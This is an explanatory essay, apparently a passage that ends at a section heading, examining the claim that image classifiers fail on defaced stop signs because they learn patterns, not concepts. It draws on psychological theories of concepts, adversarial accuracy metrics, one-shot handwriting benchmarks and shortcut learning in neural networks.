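# Human concepts and learned patterns in image recognition, and what the difference means for robustness

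## What does the defaced stop sign argument claim?

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Most programs that do it are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on example pictures, not from rules that a programmer wrote. The simplest kind is a classifier, which takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a score for each label. Classifiers do very well on ordinary photographs, but a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture can switch the label to something absurd, even when a person sees nothing that would justify the switch. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace attacks on spam filters back to 2004 and date the method that works on neural networks to 2013, when two research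 groups found it independently.

The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few stickers or strips of tape on it. A driver still recognizes the sign, but a classifier that is nearly perfect on clean signs can label it a speed limit sign. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers, Marcus Comiter (2019) argued that this happens because people learn concepts, while networks learn brittle patterns tied to a label. Comiter was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, and the university's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published the report.

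(In his version the tape turns the stop sign into a green light. Vassilev and colleagues give the well-known case as a speed limit sign, which is the more plausible mistake. A classifier can only return labels on its list, and a program trained on road signs alone would have no "green light" to return.)

### The argument in steps

Comiter's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A network extracts patterns from examples. From hundreds or thousands of pictures of stop signs, the training procedure picks out what they share, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the letters S, T, O and P. Given a new picture, the network checks for those patterns and returns the label that goes with them.
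2. The patterns work on data like the training data. If the examples include signs in sun and shade, by day and by night, head-on and at an angle, the network copes with all of these. He grants that on many tasks it can outperform people.
3. An attacker can make variations that the data never held. The dataset is finite and the ways to put tape on a sign are endless. The tape doesn't have to make the sign look like a green light. It only has to disturb the few patterns on which the label depends.
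4. A person has the concept and is not misled. Somebody who had never seen graffiti would still recognise a stop sign underneath it. The network has nothing of the kind. It knows only that certain patterns "correspond to a label named 'stop sign.'"
5. So an attacker can make a system fail "under contested conditions", that is, wherever someone is trying to make it fail, even if the system is extremely successful in normal use.

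The argument depends mostly on step 4, because step 3 alone would imply failures that don't occur. People have also seen only finitely many stop signs, and weather and wear produce endless pictures that no dataset contained, most of which cause a good network no trouble. Step 4 says that a learner needs the concept of a stop sign to cope with novelty. The report never defines "concept", but a reasonable working definition is what a person knows about a kind of thing: how it looks, what it is for, and which changes leave it the same thing.

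Comiter says that people form concepts by seeing many examples of an object and storing what they learn, and he describes machine learning as analogous. In his account, the two differ in what the process produces and in what knowledge is there before it starts. He thinks that people bring baseline knowledge to a new example and that a network brings none.

He also calls neural networks black boxes, and writes that nobody fully understands how they learn, or even what. If so, it is unclear how he can know, as step 4 claims, that a network hasn't learned the concept. As far as the text shows, he infers that the network lacks the concept from the fact that tape fools it. But then the missing concept can't also explain why tape fools the network, at least not without evidence from somewhere else. That evidence could come from looking inside networks, or from comparing their mistakes with people's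 mistakes on pictures that no attacker has altered.

His opening analogy, the inflatable tanks that fooled German photo analysts in 1944, has a smaller problem, because those analysts certainly had the concept of a tank. He answers that they had only photographs to go on and so fell back on matching patterns. That seems right, but it means that having a concept protects people from being fooled only when they can see enough.

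### Three claims

The argument bundles together three claims that evidence can test separately:

1. People and networks learn different things.
2. That difference causes the failures.
3. The failures matter in the field.

If people and networks learned the same things, one would expect them to stumble on the same images, and one would expect an image built to fool a network to tempt people as well. A recent and rather extreme case for a difference comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. Their pictures were tiny, 3,072 numbers each. The network's set for a class spread out in about 3,060 independent directions, which is nearly every way in which such a picture can vary. Real photographs of the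 same class, by the same measure, spread out in about 10. So the network's "cats" include a vast number of images that look like noise to a person. (The paper speaks of a network's "class concepts". Comiter would presumably reply that a set like this is no concept at all.)

The causal claim could fail even if the difference is real. A network might use features that no person would recognise and still give the same answer when tape is added to a sign, or it might use fairly human features and still change its answer, for some reason related to the large number of inputs. Salvatore and colleagues found that, among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better. They also argue geometrically that a huge set should make a network fragile, because if the "cat" set fills almost all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. This fits the causal claim, but a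 correlation over 18 networks doesn't establish it. A cleaner test is to make a network more like people and see whether it becomes harder to attack.

Whether anyone can fix these weaknesses depends on what causes them. Comiter holds that they are limits of the method, not bugs a programmer could patch. If a network fails because it lacks a concept, training it to withstand one pattern of tape leaves it vulnerable to the next. A narrower repair might work if the cause is narrower.

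He imagines an attacker paralysing a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape. That would take more than one wrong label. The tape has to work on a camera in a moving car, the car has to act on the label with nothing else to correct it, and somebody has to want to do it. He concedes in a footnote that working products may contain a fair amount of hand-built engineering around the learned part, though he expects them to stay vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks only in research settings. They also describe a field case in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Real systems do face attackers, but those attackers may not use the methods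 common in the research literature.

### The vocabulary

Comiter calls all of this an "AI attack". In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had one quibble, which was that nobody else used this term and security researchers say "adversarial learning". In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, the taped stop sign is an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker alters the input to a trained network. Comiter also discusses tampering with the training data, but that is a separate threat and the stop sign argument doesn't depend on it.

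A *feature* is any property of an image that a network computes and uses to score labels, whether or not a person would notice it. Redness could be a feature, and so could a faint texture that has no name. The "patterns" in the argument are features. The *training distribution* is the range of images that the training examples came from, including how often each kind of image occurs. For most road datasets, a stop sign at noon is well inside this distribution, but a stop sign lying face up in a pond probably isn't.

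A *distortion* is damage that nobody chose with a particular network in mind, such as blur, noise, mud or randomly placed stickers. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change that someone computed to make a network give a wrong label. Tape on a sign can be either one, depending only on how someone chose where to put it.

How an attacker computes a perturbation depends on what they know about the network. In a *white-box attack*, they have full access to its internals and can rely largely on textbook optimisation methods. Researchers make this generous assumption because it shows how a system fares against the worst attacker it could meet. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker lacks that access, so they build their own network, which Comiter calls a "copy model", attack it, and try the result on the target. Transfer attacks work often enough to worry people. Vassilev and colleagues report one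 proposed reason, which is that different networks trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between labels. An attacker who can send images to the target and see its answers can instead search by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Two accuracies

"Extremely successful" and "easily made to fail" sound like contradictory descriptions of one program. They aren't, because they refer to two different measurements.

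Take $n$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns on image $x$. The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Standard accuracy is the ordinary share of right answers:

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}$$

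For adversarial accuracy, first fix a set $\Delta$ of changes that an attacker may make, including no change at all. Then score each image by the worst of them:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{d\in\Delta} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+d)=y_i\}$$

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right under every allowed change. A single bad one makes it 0.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten test images, five stop signs and five speed limit signs, so its standard accuracy is 100%. Each sign can then be left alone or given one small sticker in any of 999 places, and on each sign one sticker position makes the classifier get the label wrong. If one of these 1,000 options is picked at random, the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, which is its average-case performance. An attacker who can find the bad position on every sign makes the classifier fail every time, so its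 worst-case performance, or adversarial accuracy, is 0%. If only three of the signs had a bad position, adversarial accuracy would be 70%.

Real networks show a pattern like the toy example's. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for such measurements. One of its test sets is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. On RobustBench, a network with ordinary training gets 94.78% of the clean images right, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The leaderboard for distortions lists a network of the same design and standard accuracy, which gets 73.46% right on average across many types and strengths of damage. The distortions and the attacks come from different sets of changes, so the match with the toy example isn't exact, but the contrast is if anything starker.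 Damage that anyone can see lowers accuracy by about 21 points, while changes that are hard to see at all lower it to zero.

A model with ordinary training scores zero under attack, but the top entry on the same leaderboard, which was specially trained, scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images.

The measured figure is also only an upper bound. Checking every allowed change would take too much computation for any network of useful size, so Croce and colleagues run a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and count an image as safe if all four fail. A better attack can only lower the score. One defence on the leaderboard scored 18.50% against AutoAttack but dropped to 7.40% when researchers tried other attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, uses milder attacks for its own comparisons. It reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without special training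 below 10%, and cites criticism that AutoAttack alters images enough to make the tampering easy to detect.

Many papers call this quantity "robust accuracy". *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses the term "adversarial accuracy" but requires only that the label stay the same under every allowed change, not that it be correct. A program that answers "stop sign" to everything would score 100% by that definition, but only 50% on the ten toy signs by the formula above.

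The set $\Delta$ of allowed changes deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Croce and colleagues say that researchers typically choose it so that every allowed change preserves the true label, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes it as a set of invariants that a good model should satisfy. But knowing which changes leave a stop sign a stop sign is part of having the concept, so researchers who choose $\Delta$ this way are writing a piece of the human concept into the formula by hand. The piece is very small, because $\Delta$ includes tiny shifts in pixel values but not a coat of graffiti. Croce and colleagues accordingly treat resistance to tiny shifts as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

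Comiter compares people's average case with the network's worst case, because his person faces distortions such as dirt and graffiti while his network faces tape placed exactly where it causes an error. A fair test would show both the same damage. People's worst case is much harder to measure, since nobody has the full access to a driver's visual system that a white-box attack requires. Failing to find a sticker that fools people is weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that a few dozen random stickers would probably never expose the toy classifier's weakness.

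## How does a person recognise a stop sign covered in graffiti?

Comiter's argument holds only if people have a concept of a stop sign and use it to recognise the sign despite the graffiti. Psychologists have studied concepts in the laboratory for about a century and still disagree about what a concept is. Most have favoured one of four accounts, in which concepts are definitions, prototypes, stored examples or small theories. Two of these accounts are entirely statistical, which makes it harder to contrast concepts with learned patterns, as Comiter does.

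### Definitions and prototypes

According to the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that every member of a kind meets and nothing else does. A triangle, for example, is a closed figure with three straight sides. Stop signs seem to fit this account unusually well because they have a written definition. The US federal manual on traffic signs requires white lettering on a red octagon.

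Taken literally, though, the definition fails on the first can of spray paint. If someone has painted over the S, or the sun has bleached the red to pink, the sign no longer meets the conditions. One could define a stop sign by its legal status instead, as a sign that the road authority put there to make drivers stop, and graffiti leaves that untouched. But a driver can't see legal status, so this version gives them nothing to recognise the sign by. (And for most everyday kinds, such as games or furniture, nobody has produced a definition that works.)

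In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, showed that people treat some members of a kind as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. She and Carolyn Mervis found that the better examples share more features with other members. A definition can't account for these differences, since a thing either meets its conditions or doesn't. Prototype theory accounts for them by proposing that people store a summary of the typical member and assign a new thing to whichever summary it resembles most. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, describe the prototype as "a statistical average or an abstraction of all instances" that a person has observed as members.

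On the prototype account, the defaced sign is a poor example of a stop sign, but still much closer to the typical stop sign than to the typical example of anything else. People should get slower and less sure as the graffiti spreads, which seems right. The account's weakness is that it treats all departures from the prototype alike. A sticker makes the sign less typical in the same way an odd shape would, and nothing in the prototype marks the sticker as irrelevant to whether the object is a stop sign.

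### Stored examples

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people don't need the average at all. They keep the individual examples and compare each new thing with those. Robert Nosofsky at Indiana University turned this into a general mathematical model, and Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets it out in a few lines. Each example is a point in a psychological space whose dimensions are the properties that people notice. If $x_{im}$ is the value of thing $i$ on dimension $m$, then for dimensions that people easily tell apart, the distance between things $i$ and $j$ is the sum of their differences, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

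$$d_{ij}=\sum_m |x_{im}-x_{jm}|, \qquad s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$$

The probability that a person puts thing $i$ in category $J$ is its summed similarity to the stored members of $J$, as a share of its summed similarity to everything stored:

$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}N_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_K\sum_{k\in K}N_k\,s_{ik}}$$

Here $N_j$ is how often the person has seen example $j$. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a factor less than one, so two things are highly similar only if they match on all dimensions.

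Suppose a driver remembers ten stop signs and ten speed limit signs, each seen once. The two kinds differ on four dimensions: outline, colour, wording and place. Each mismatch adds 2.12 to the distance, a value borrowed from one of Nosofsky's fits to a quite different experiment, so one mismatch cuts similarity from 1 to about 0.12. If graffiti hides the wording, the sign mismatches every remembered stop sign on one dimension and every remembered speed limit sign on four, and the formula gives "stop sign" a probability of 99.8%. The probability falls to 98.6% if the colour is spoiled too, 89% if three dimensions are lost, and 50% if all four are.

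The model also computes familiarity, which is the summed similarity to everything in memory regardless of category. In the toy example, familiarity is about 10 for a clean stop sign and 1.2 for the sign with hidden wording. A driver can therefore be nearly certain both that a vandalised sign is a stop sign and that they have never seen one like it, which roughly matches how it feels to see such a sign.

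Nosofsky tested the two quantities on data from Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who in 1977 had taught people to sort descriptions of club members into clubs by age, education and marital status. Afterwards, people were most confident when classifying the typical member of each club, which they had never seen. In recognition, they were most confident about the examples that had come up most often. Other psychologists had taken this as proof that people store an average alongside the instances. Nosofsky closely reproduced both orderings using only stored instances and one adjustable number, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. People may still have prototypes, but the best-known evidence for them, confident classification of a typical member never seen before, is weak.

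Nosofsky's model greatly underestimated how well people would remember one description in the experiment. Certain values meant that a person belonged to neither club, whatever else was true of them, and this description was made up entirely of such values. Nosofsky suspected that people were paying special attention to them. The octagon similarly identifies a stop sign by itself, since the US manual reserves the shape for that sign. A model that weighs all mismatches equally therefore probably understates how much a driver gets from the outline.

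Neither of these accounts supports the contrast Comiter wants to draw. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, people acquire prototypes by "a simple statistical-associative process". Exemplar models are mathematically close to kernel logistic regression, an ordinary statistical classifier. Machine learning researchers have built networks of both kinds. A *prototypical network* averages its examples of each class and picks the nearest average, while a *matching network* compares a new image with the stored examples one by one. If Rosch or Nosofsky is right, the person at the junction is matching patterns too. In the toy example, the list of dimensions protects them, because a few stickers can't change outline, colour, wording and place all at once. With a thousand faint textures in the same formula, a well-placed sticker might change many of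 them together.

### Small theories

Gregory Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain why people group things under one concept, because any two things are similar in endlessly many ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than ten tonnes, and both can be dropped. Murphy and Medin proposed that people determine which similarities matter by using a rough theory of the kind, which covers what it is for, how its properties are related, and what caused them. In their best-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk because that would explain the jump, though hardly anyone has "jumps into pools in clothes" stored as a feature of drunk people.

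This is the most natural of the four accounts for the defaced sign. A driver knows why the sign is there, why it is red, and that people put stickers on things. The sticker has a separate cause, which came after the sign was made and is unrelated to the sign's purpose, so the driver can ignore it. Unlike the similarity models, this account also predicts that drivers will recognise that a small white panel under the sign reading "except right turn" changes what they have to do, while a white sticker of the same size doesn't, even if the sticker changes the picture more.

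Frank Keil's experiments with children in the 1980s tested how much origins matter. He told them about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Five-year-olds mostly said it was now a skunk, while most nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffee pot remade into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it was now a feeder. Signs are rather like the coffee pot. Workers can turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign by cutting it down and repainting it, but putting stickers on it doesn't make it one.

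Murphy and Medin offered no formula, however, and it is hard to predict a reaction time or an error rate from the claim that people have a theory. Critics have complained that the account lumps together several problems, such as what makes a concept useful and what makes it refer to the right things, and that comparing concepts to theories helps with few of them. A small child can point out a stop sign without knowing any traffic law. A theory about stickers is also no use until the driver has seen that there are patches and that they lie on an octagon.

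### Parts, hidden edges and outlines

In Irving Biederman's 1987 theory of recognition by components, the visual system breaks an object into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. He called them geons and thought that about 36 would be enough. According to the theory, people recognise an object as an arrangement of a few geons. They identify each geon from properties of its edges that stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether two edges are parallel or where they meet. People could usually name a complicated object, such as an aeroplane, from a brief flash of three or four of its nine parts.

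Biederman also erased parts of the lines in drawings of everyday objects. People could mostly still name the object when he removed the middles of the lines, but mostly couldn't when he removed a similar amount at the corners and joins. Covering the eight corners of a stop sign should therefore confuse people more than covering its face, and very little graffiti covers the corners. But the theory is of limited help with road signs, because they are all thin plates on posts. Geons help distinguish a sign from a mailbox but do little to distinguish one sign from another, for which people need the outline, the colour and the word.

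Covered edges are less of a problem than one might expect, because people fill them in. Albert Bregman, a psychologist at McGill University, demonstrated this in 1981. He cut several letter Bs into fragments, which were very hard to read on plain paper. When he drew an ink blot over the gaps, the Bs became obvious, even though the blot added no information about the letters. When people can see what is covering a shape, their visual system treats the fragments as parts of something that continues underneath. Otherwise, it treats the ends of the fragments as real ends. So a visible sticker hides part of a stop sign but also helps people see that the sign continues underneath.

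People also lean heavily on outlines when they learn what a word means. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds and adults a small U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". Then they asked which other objects were daxes. People mostly accepted things of the same shape even if those were much larger or made of sponge or wire, and turned down things of the same size and material with another shape. The preference was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds and strongest in adults. It was weaker when the experimenters used no name and just asked what went together. (Whether networks have this shape bias is a matter for their training, and the early answer was that they tend to prefer texture.)

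Researchers disagree about where children get the bias. Some think children understand that shape is a clue to what kind of thing an object is. Smith and her colleagues held that children pick the bias up from the first words they learn, since most early nouns name things that are alike in shape. When they taught toddlers a few shape-based names over several weeks, the toddlers began to apply other new names to objects of the same shape, and they learned object names faster outside the laboratory. If Smith and her colleagues are right, one of the most human-looking features of recognition is itself a pattern learned from examples.

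People can recognise a damaged stop sign because its shape, colour, wording and position at a junction all indicate the same thing. No other sign has that shape, and different kinds of damage or poor viewing conditions affect different cues. The colour is the first to become hard to see at dusk, while the shape is visible even from behind. Graffiti mostly obscures the word, so people can still rely on the other cues.

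### The sticker as an explanation

Bayes' rule shows how knowledge about stickers could do its work without anything mysterious. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the sign must be either a stop sign ($S$) or a speed limit sign ($L$), and that the viewer has three pieces of evidence: the place, a red octagonal outline, and white patches across the face. If the outline and the patches are independent once the kind of sign is fixed, then

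$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{evidence})}{P(L\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(\text{outline}\mid S)}{P(\text{outline}\mid L)}\times\frac{P(\text{patches}\mid S)}{P(\text{patches}\mid L)}$$

At a spot like this one, stop signs outnumber speed limit signs nine to one. The probability of seeing a red octagon is 0.95 if this is a stop sign and 0.001 if it is a speed limit sign in bad light. Clean stop signs almost never show white patches like these, so we can assign the patches a probability of 0.0001 if this is a clean stop sign. American speed limit signs are mostly white, so we can assign the patches a probability of 0.5 if this is a speed limit sign.

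For a viewer who has never heard of stickers, the odds that the object is a stop sign are 9 × 950 × 0.0002, or about 1.7 to 1. The viewer concludes that it is a stop sign, but with only 63% confidence.

A second viewer knows that about 5% of signs have stickers on them, and that stickers on a stop sign would produce patches like these one time in five. For this viewer, the probability of patches on a stop sign is $0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.2$, or about 0.0101, a hundred times higher than before. The probability for a speed limit sign is 0.5 with or without stickers. The odds in favour of a stop sign are now about 173 to 1, so the viewer is 99.4% confident that it is one. Given that it is a stop sign, the viewer is also 99% sure that the patches are stickers. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because the stickers account for the white patches and make them much weaker evidence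 against a stop sign. Even if stickers were ten times rarer, the viewer would still be 95% confident that the sign is a stop sign.

A learner with no idea of what a sticker is could reach the same 99.4% just by seeing enough stop signs to notice that about one in a hundred has white patches. But it would have to start again when something new turned up, such as a green sticker, a bird's nest or a lost-cat poster, while a learner that knows things get stuck on signs would already have a rough answer. This is the best argument for Comiter's step from novelty to concepts, and it supports a particular kind of statistical knowledge, that of how pictures of signs come about.

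The example assumes that the viewer reads the outline correctly and sees the patches as patches. An attacker who could corrupt this perception would bypass the reasoning. Whether anyone can do that to people is a separate experimental question.

### Learning from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used handwriting to test whether knowing how an image came about helps a learner. Their dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, most of them unfamiliar to any one person. Forty people, recruited online, saw a single image of a new character from one of ten alphabets and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet in someone else's handwriting. They made errors 4.5% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from guessing. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019),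 in *The Omniglot challenge*, later called the 4.5% an upper bound, since the participants worked fast and had no incentive to be careful.

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a program built to match human performance, represents a character as a procedure for drawing it. Each stroke lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts, and is made up of smaller movements. Relations specify where one stroke starts on another. Given one image, BPL searches for the few drawing procedures most likely to have produced it. It then refits each procedure to a candidate image, allowing for a shaky hand, and scores how probable that image is as another product of the same procedure. As in the sticker example, this reasoning explains an image by its causes, which here are pen strokes.

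BPL had an error rate of 3.3%. A standard convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition at the time, had an error rate of 13.5%, and a network built for one-example comparison had 8.0%. When Lake and colleagues stopped BPL from building characters out of several strokes, its error rate rose to 14.0%. When they instead removed its learned knowledge of how much a character varies from one person's version to the next, the rate rose to 11.0%.

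The comparison wasn't quite even. All the systems first trained on 30 other alphabets, but BPL also had recordings of the pen movements, while the networks had only the finished images. However, when the training set was cut to five alphabets, BPL did nearly as well, while the standard network's error rate rose to more than 22%. Few people know 30 alphabets, so the smaller set is probably closer to human experience.

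Networks have since caught up on the original task, though progress was slow at first. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network on that task and got 13.7% errors, no better than the network of 2015. Another design had reached 1.5%, but it used random distortions and extra training characters made by rotating the old ones. Then Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained a network to match two images part by part. It made 2.5% errors without any extra characters.

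| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% (two sets) |
| Standard convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network (retrained 2019) | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |
| Part-matching network (2021) | 2.5% | 21% |
| Part-matching network with rotated characters (2021) | 1.75% | 4.9% |

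Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but it relied on the information that the 20 test images in a round were all different characters, which let the network work by elimination. According to *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (2022), the benchmark has only 400 test images, in 20 rounds of 20. The gap between 3.3% and 2.5% is therefore about three characters, so the order at the top means little.

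The right-hand column is more informative. With five alphabets and no rotated copies, the network that beats people on the full training set gets a fifth of the characters wrong. Adding rotated copies lowers this to 4.9%, but it means training on many invented characters that no person practises on. People and networks once differed in error rate, and now differ mostly in how much background they need to reach a low one. That is evidence for the first of the three claims in Comiter's argument, that people and networks learn different things. It doesn't test the second, because all these characters were clean, and a learner that picks up a character quickly may still be easy to fool about it.

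Lake and colleagues would add that picking out a character was only one of five tasks. People can also draw new versions of a character, divide it into strokes and invent others in the same style. BPL does all of this, and when judges tried to tell its new versions from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Zou and Kurtz agree that networks are now close to optimal at the picking-out task and that work on them has neglected the other tasks. Their own program, which gets no background training, models a character as a few overlapping blobs of probability. It classifies fairly well, and with the help of a small network it also draws new characters that judges found broadly indistinguishable from human ones. The program contains no information about pens or strokes, so a learner with a simple statistical model of where the ink goes can do at least some of what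 looks like having a concept.

Polis and Ilin examined which parts of two images their network was comparing. On handwriting, it matched corresponding strokes, much as a person might. On photographs, the same design focused more on similar textures than on matching parts of objects.

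## What does a network learn from labelled pictures of signs?

When Polis and Ilin moved their part-matching design from handwriting to photographs, it compared textures, though nobody had programmed it to. Training only lowers the error on the training pictures, and presumably comparing textures did that. Following one picture of a stop sign through a small classifier shows how much this leaves open about what a network learns.

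### From pixels to a label

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Its possible labels are "stop", "speed limit" and "yield".

The first layer of the network consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the results. Take a 3-by-3 filter that reads only the red values, with −1 all down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over the plain red face of the sign, left and right cancel and the sum is 0. At the sign's left edge, where red rises from 0.2 in the background to 0.9 on the sign, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1. The network slides the filter across the whole picture, replaces negative sums with 0, and so gets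 a map of where red begins. (The sliding operation is a convolution, hence "convolutional network".)

A real network has many filters in each layer, and those in the second layer run over the maps from the first. They can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner or a row of stripes, and later layers respond to combinations of those. At the end, many designs average each of the last maps over the whole picture, leaving one number per map. Each number measures how much of some pattern the picture contains, largely regardless of where the pattern appears. These numbers are the features that the network uses to choose the label. A late filter can cover most of the picture, so a feature may still depend on a whole outline, but there is no guarantee that any feature will.

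Write $h_j$ for the value of feature $j$. Each label $k$ has its own weight $w_{kj}$ for every feature and a constant $b_k$, which together give its score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}h_j+b_k, \qquad p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and −1 for "yield". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the classifier returns "stop".

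That is the right answer, but training doesn't stop there. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct label $y$:

$$L=-\ln p_y$$

Here the loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.349. It would have been 1.349 if the picture had shown a speed limit sign and 3.349 if it had shown a yield sign, so confident mistakes cost the most. To lower the loss, the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. For the weights in the last step, the rule is

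$$w_{kj}\leftarrow w_{kj}-\eta\,(p_k-t_k)\,h_j$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If redness is a feature with value 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, the weight from redness to "stop" rises by 0.024, while the weights to "speed limit" and "yield" fall by 0.021 and 0.003. The program works backwards through the layers with the chain rule from calculus and adjusts the filters in the same way. Then it takes the next picture.

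These formulas don't refer to octagons, traffic or what a sign is for. Renaming "stop" to "category 14" would leave every weight the same. Comiter is right, at least, that training ties patterns to a label and can use any pattern that raises $p_y$.

### When red is enough

A toy data set with equal numbers of stop signs and white American speed limit signs shows what a network can fail to learn. The network has two features. Redness is +1 on every stop sign and −1 on every speed limit sign. The octagon feature is only +0.2 and −0.2, because an untrained network responds faintly to octagons at best. With two labels, the loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the lead $m$ is the correct label's score minus the other label's score.

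Both weights start at zero. Each weight's update is proportional to the value of its feature, so the octagon's weight is always a fifth of the weight on redness. The octagon contributes only about 4% of the lead, because its small weight multiplies a small value. When the lead reaches 5, the correct label has a probability of 99.3% and the loss is 0.0067. Updates are then about 75 times smaller than at the start, and training has practically ended. Standard accuracy is 100%.

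If the sun has bleached a stop sign white, its redness is −1 and its octagon value is still +0.2. The score for "speed limit" therefore leads by 4.6, and this network assigns that label a probability of 99%.

The network could have learned to use the octagon. If redness were missing from the pictures, training would reach the same low loss with the octagon alone, though it would take about 26 times as long. Adding bleached stop signs to the training set would also help. If they made up one picture in a hundred, they would contribute about seven times as much loss as all the other pictures combined at the weights above, and training would start to raise the octagon's weight. So what the network learns depends on whether the training distribution contains signs on which red gives the wrong answer.

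*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network trained to tell dogs from cats on photographs edited to make the dogs brighter and the cats darker. The network classified them only by brightness. The paper's term for this is *gradient starvation*, because once one feature gives the right answer, the others receive almost no updates.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a simplified, very wide network with two labels and two linked features, and proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In one experiment, a network used both coordinates to classify points on a plane. When the data were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could just separate the two classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training and the standard remedies for overfitting made no difference, but a penalty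 on large scores did. The paper also notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from learning accidental patterns in its data, if the dominant feature is just as reliable in use as in training.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the general phenomenon its current name, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A *shortcut* is a feature, like redness in the toy example, that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

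One network was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Since some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, recognising the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass.

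Ordinary testing can't expose a shortcut, because researchers usually draw the test pictures from the same pool as the training pictures. The cows in the test set are also on grass. A network could therefore score almost perfectly on a set of road signs by detecting octagons, the colour red or some less obvious feature. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

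Animals take shortcuts too. The paper describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. It also describes the *blocking effect*, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts it just as well. Something very similar happened with the octagon. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, though they do much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. So a tendency to settle for the first cue that works doesn't by itself distinguish networks from creatures that have concepts.

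### A cat with an elephant's skin

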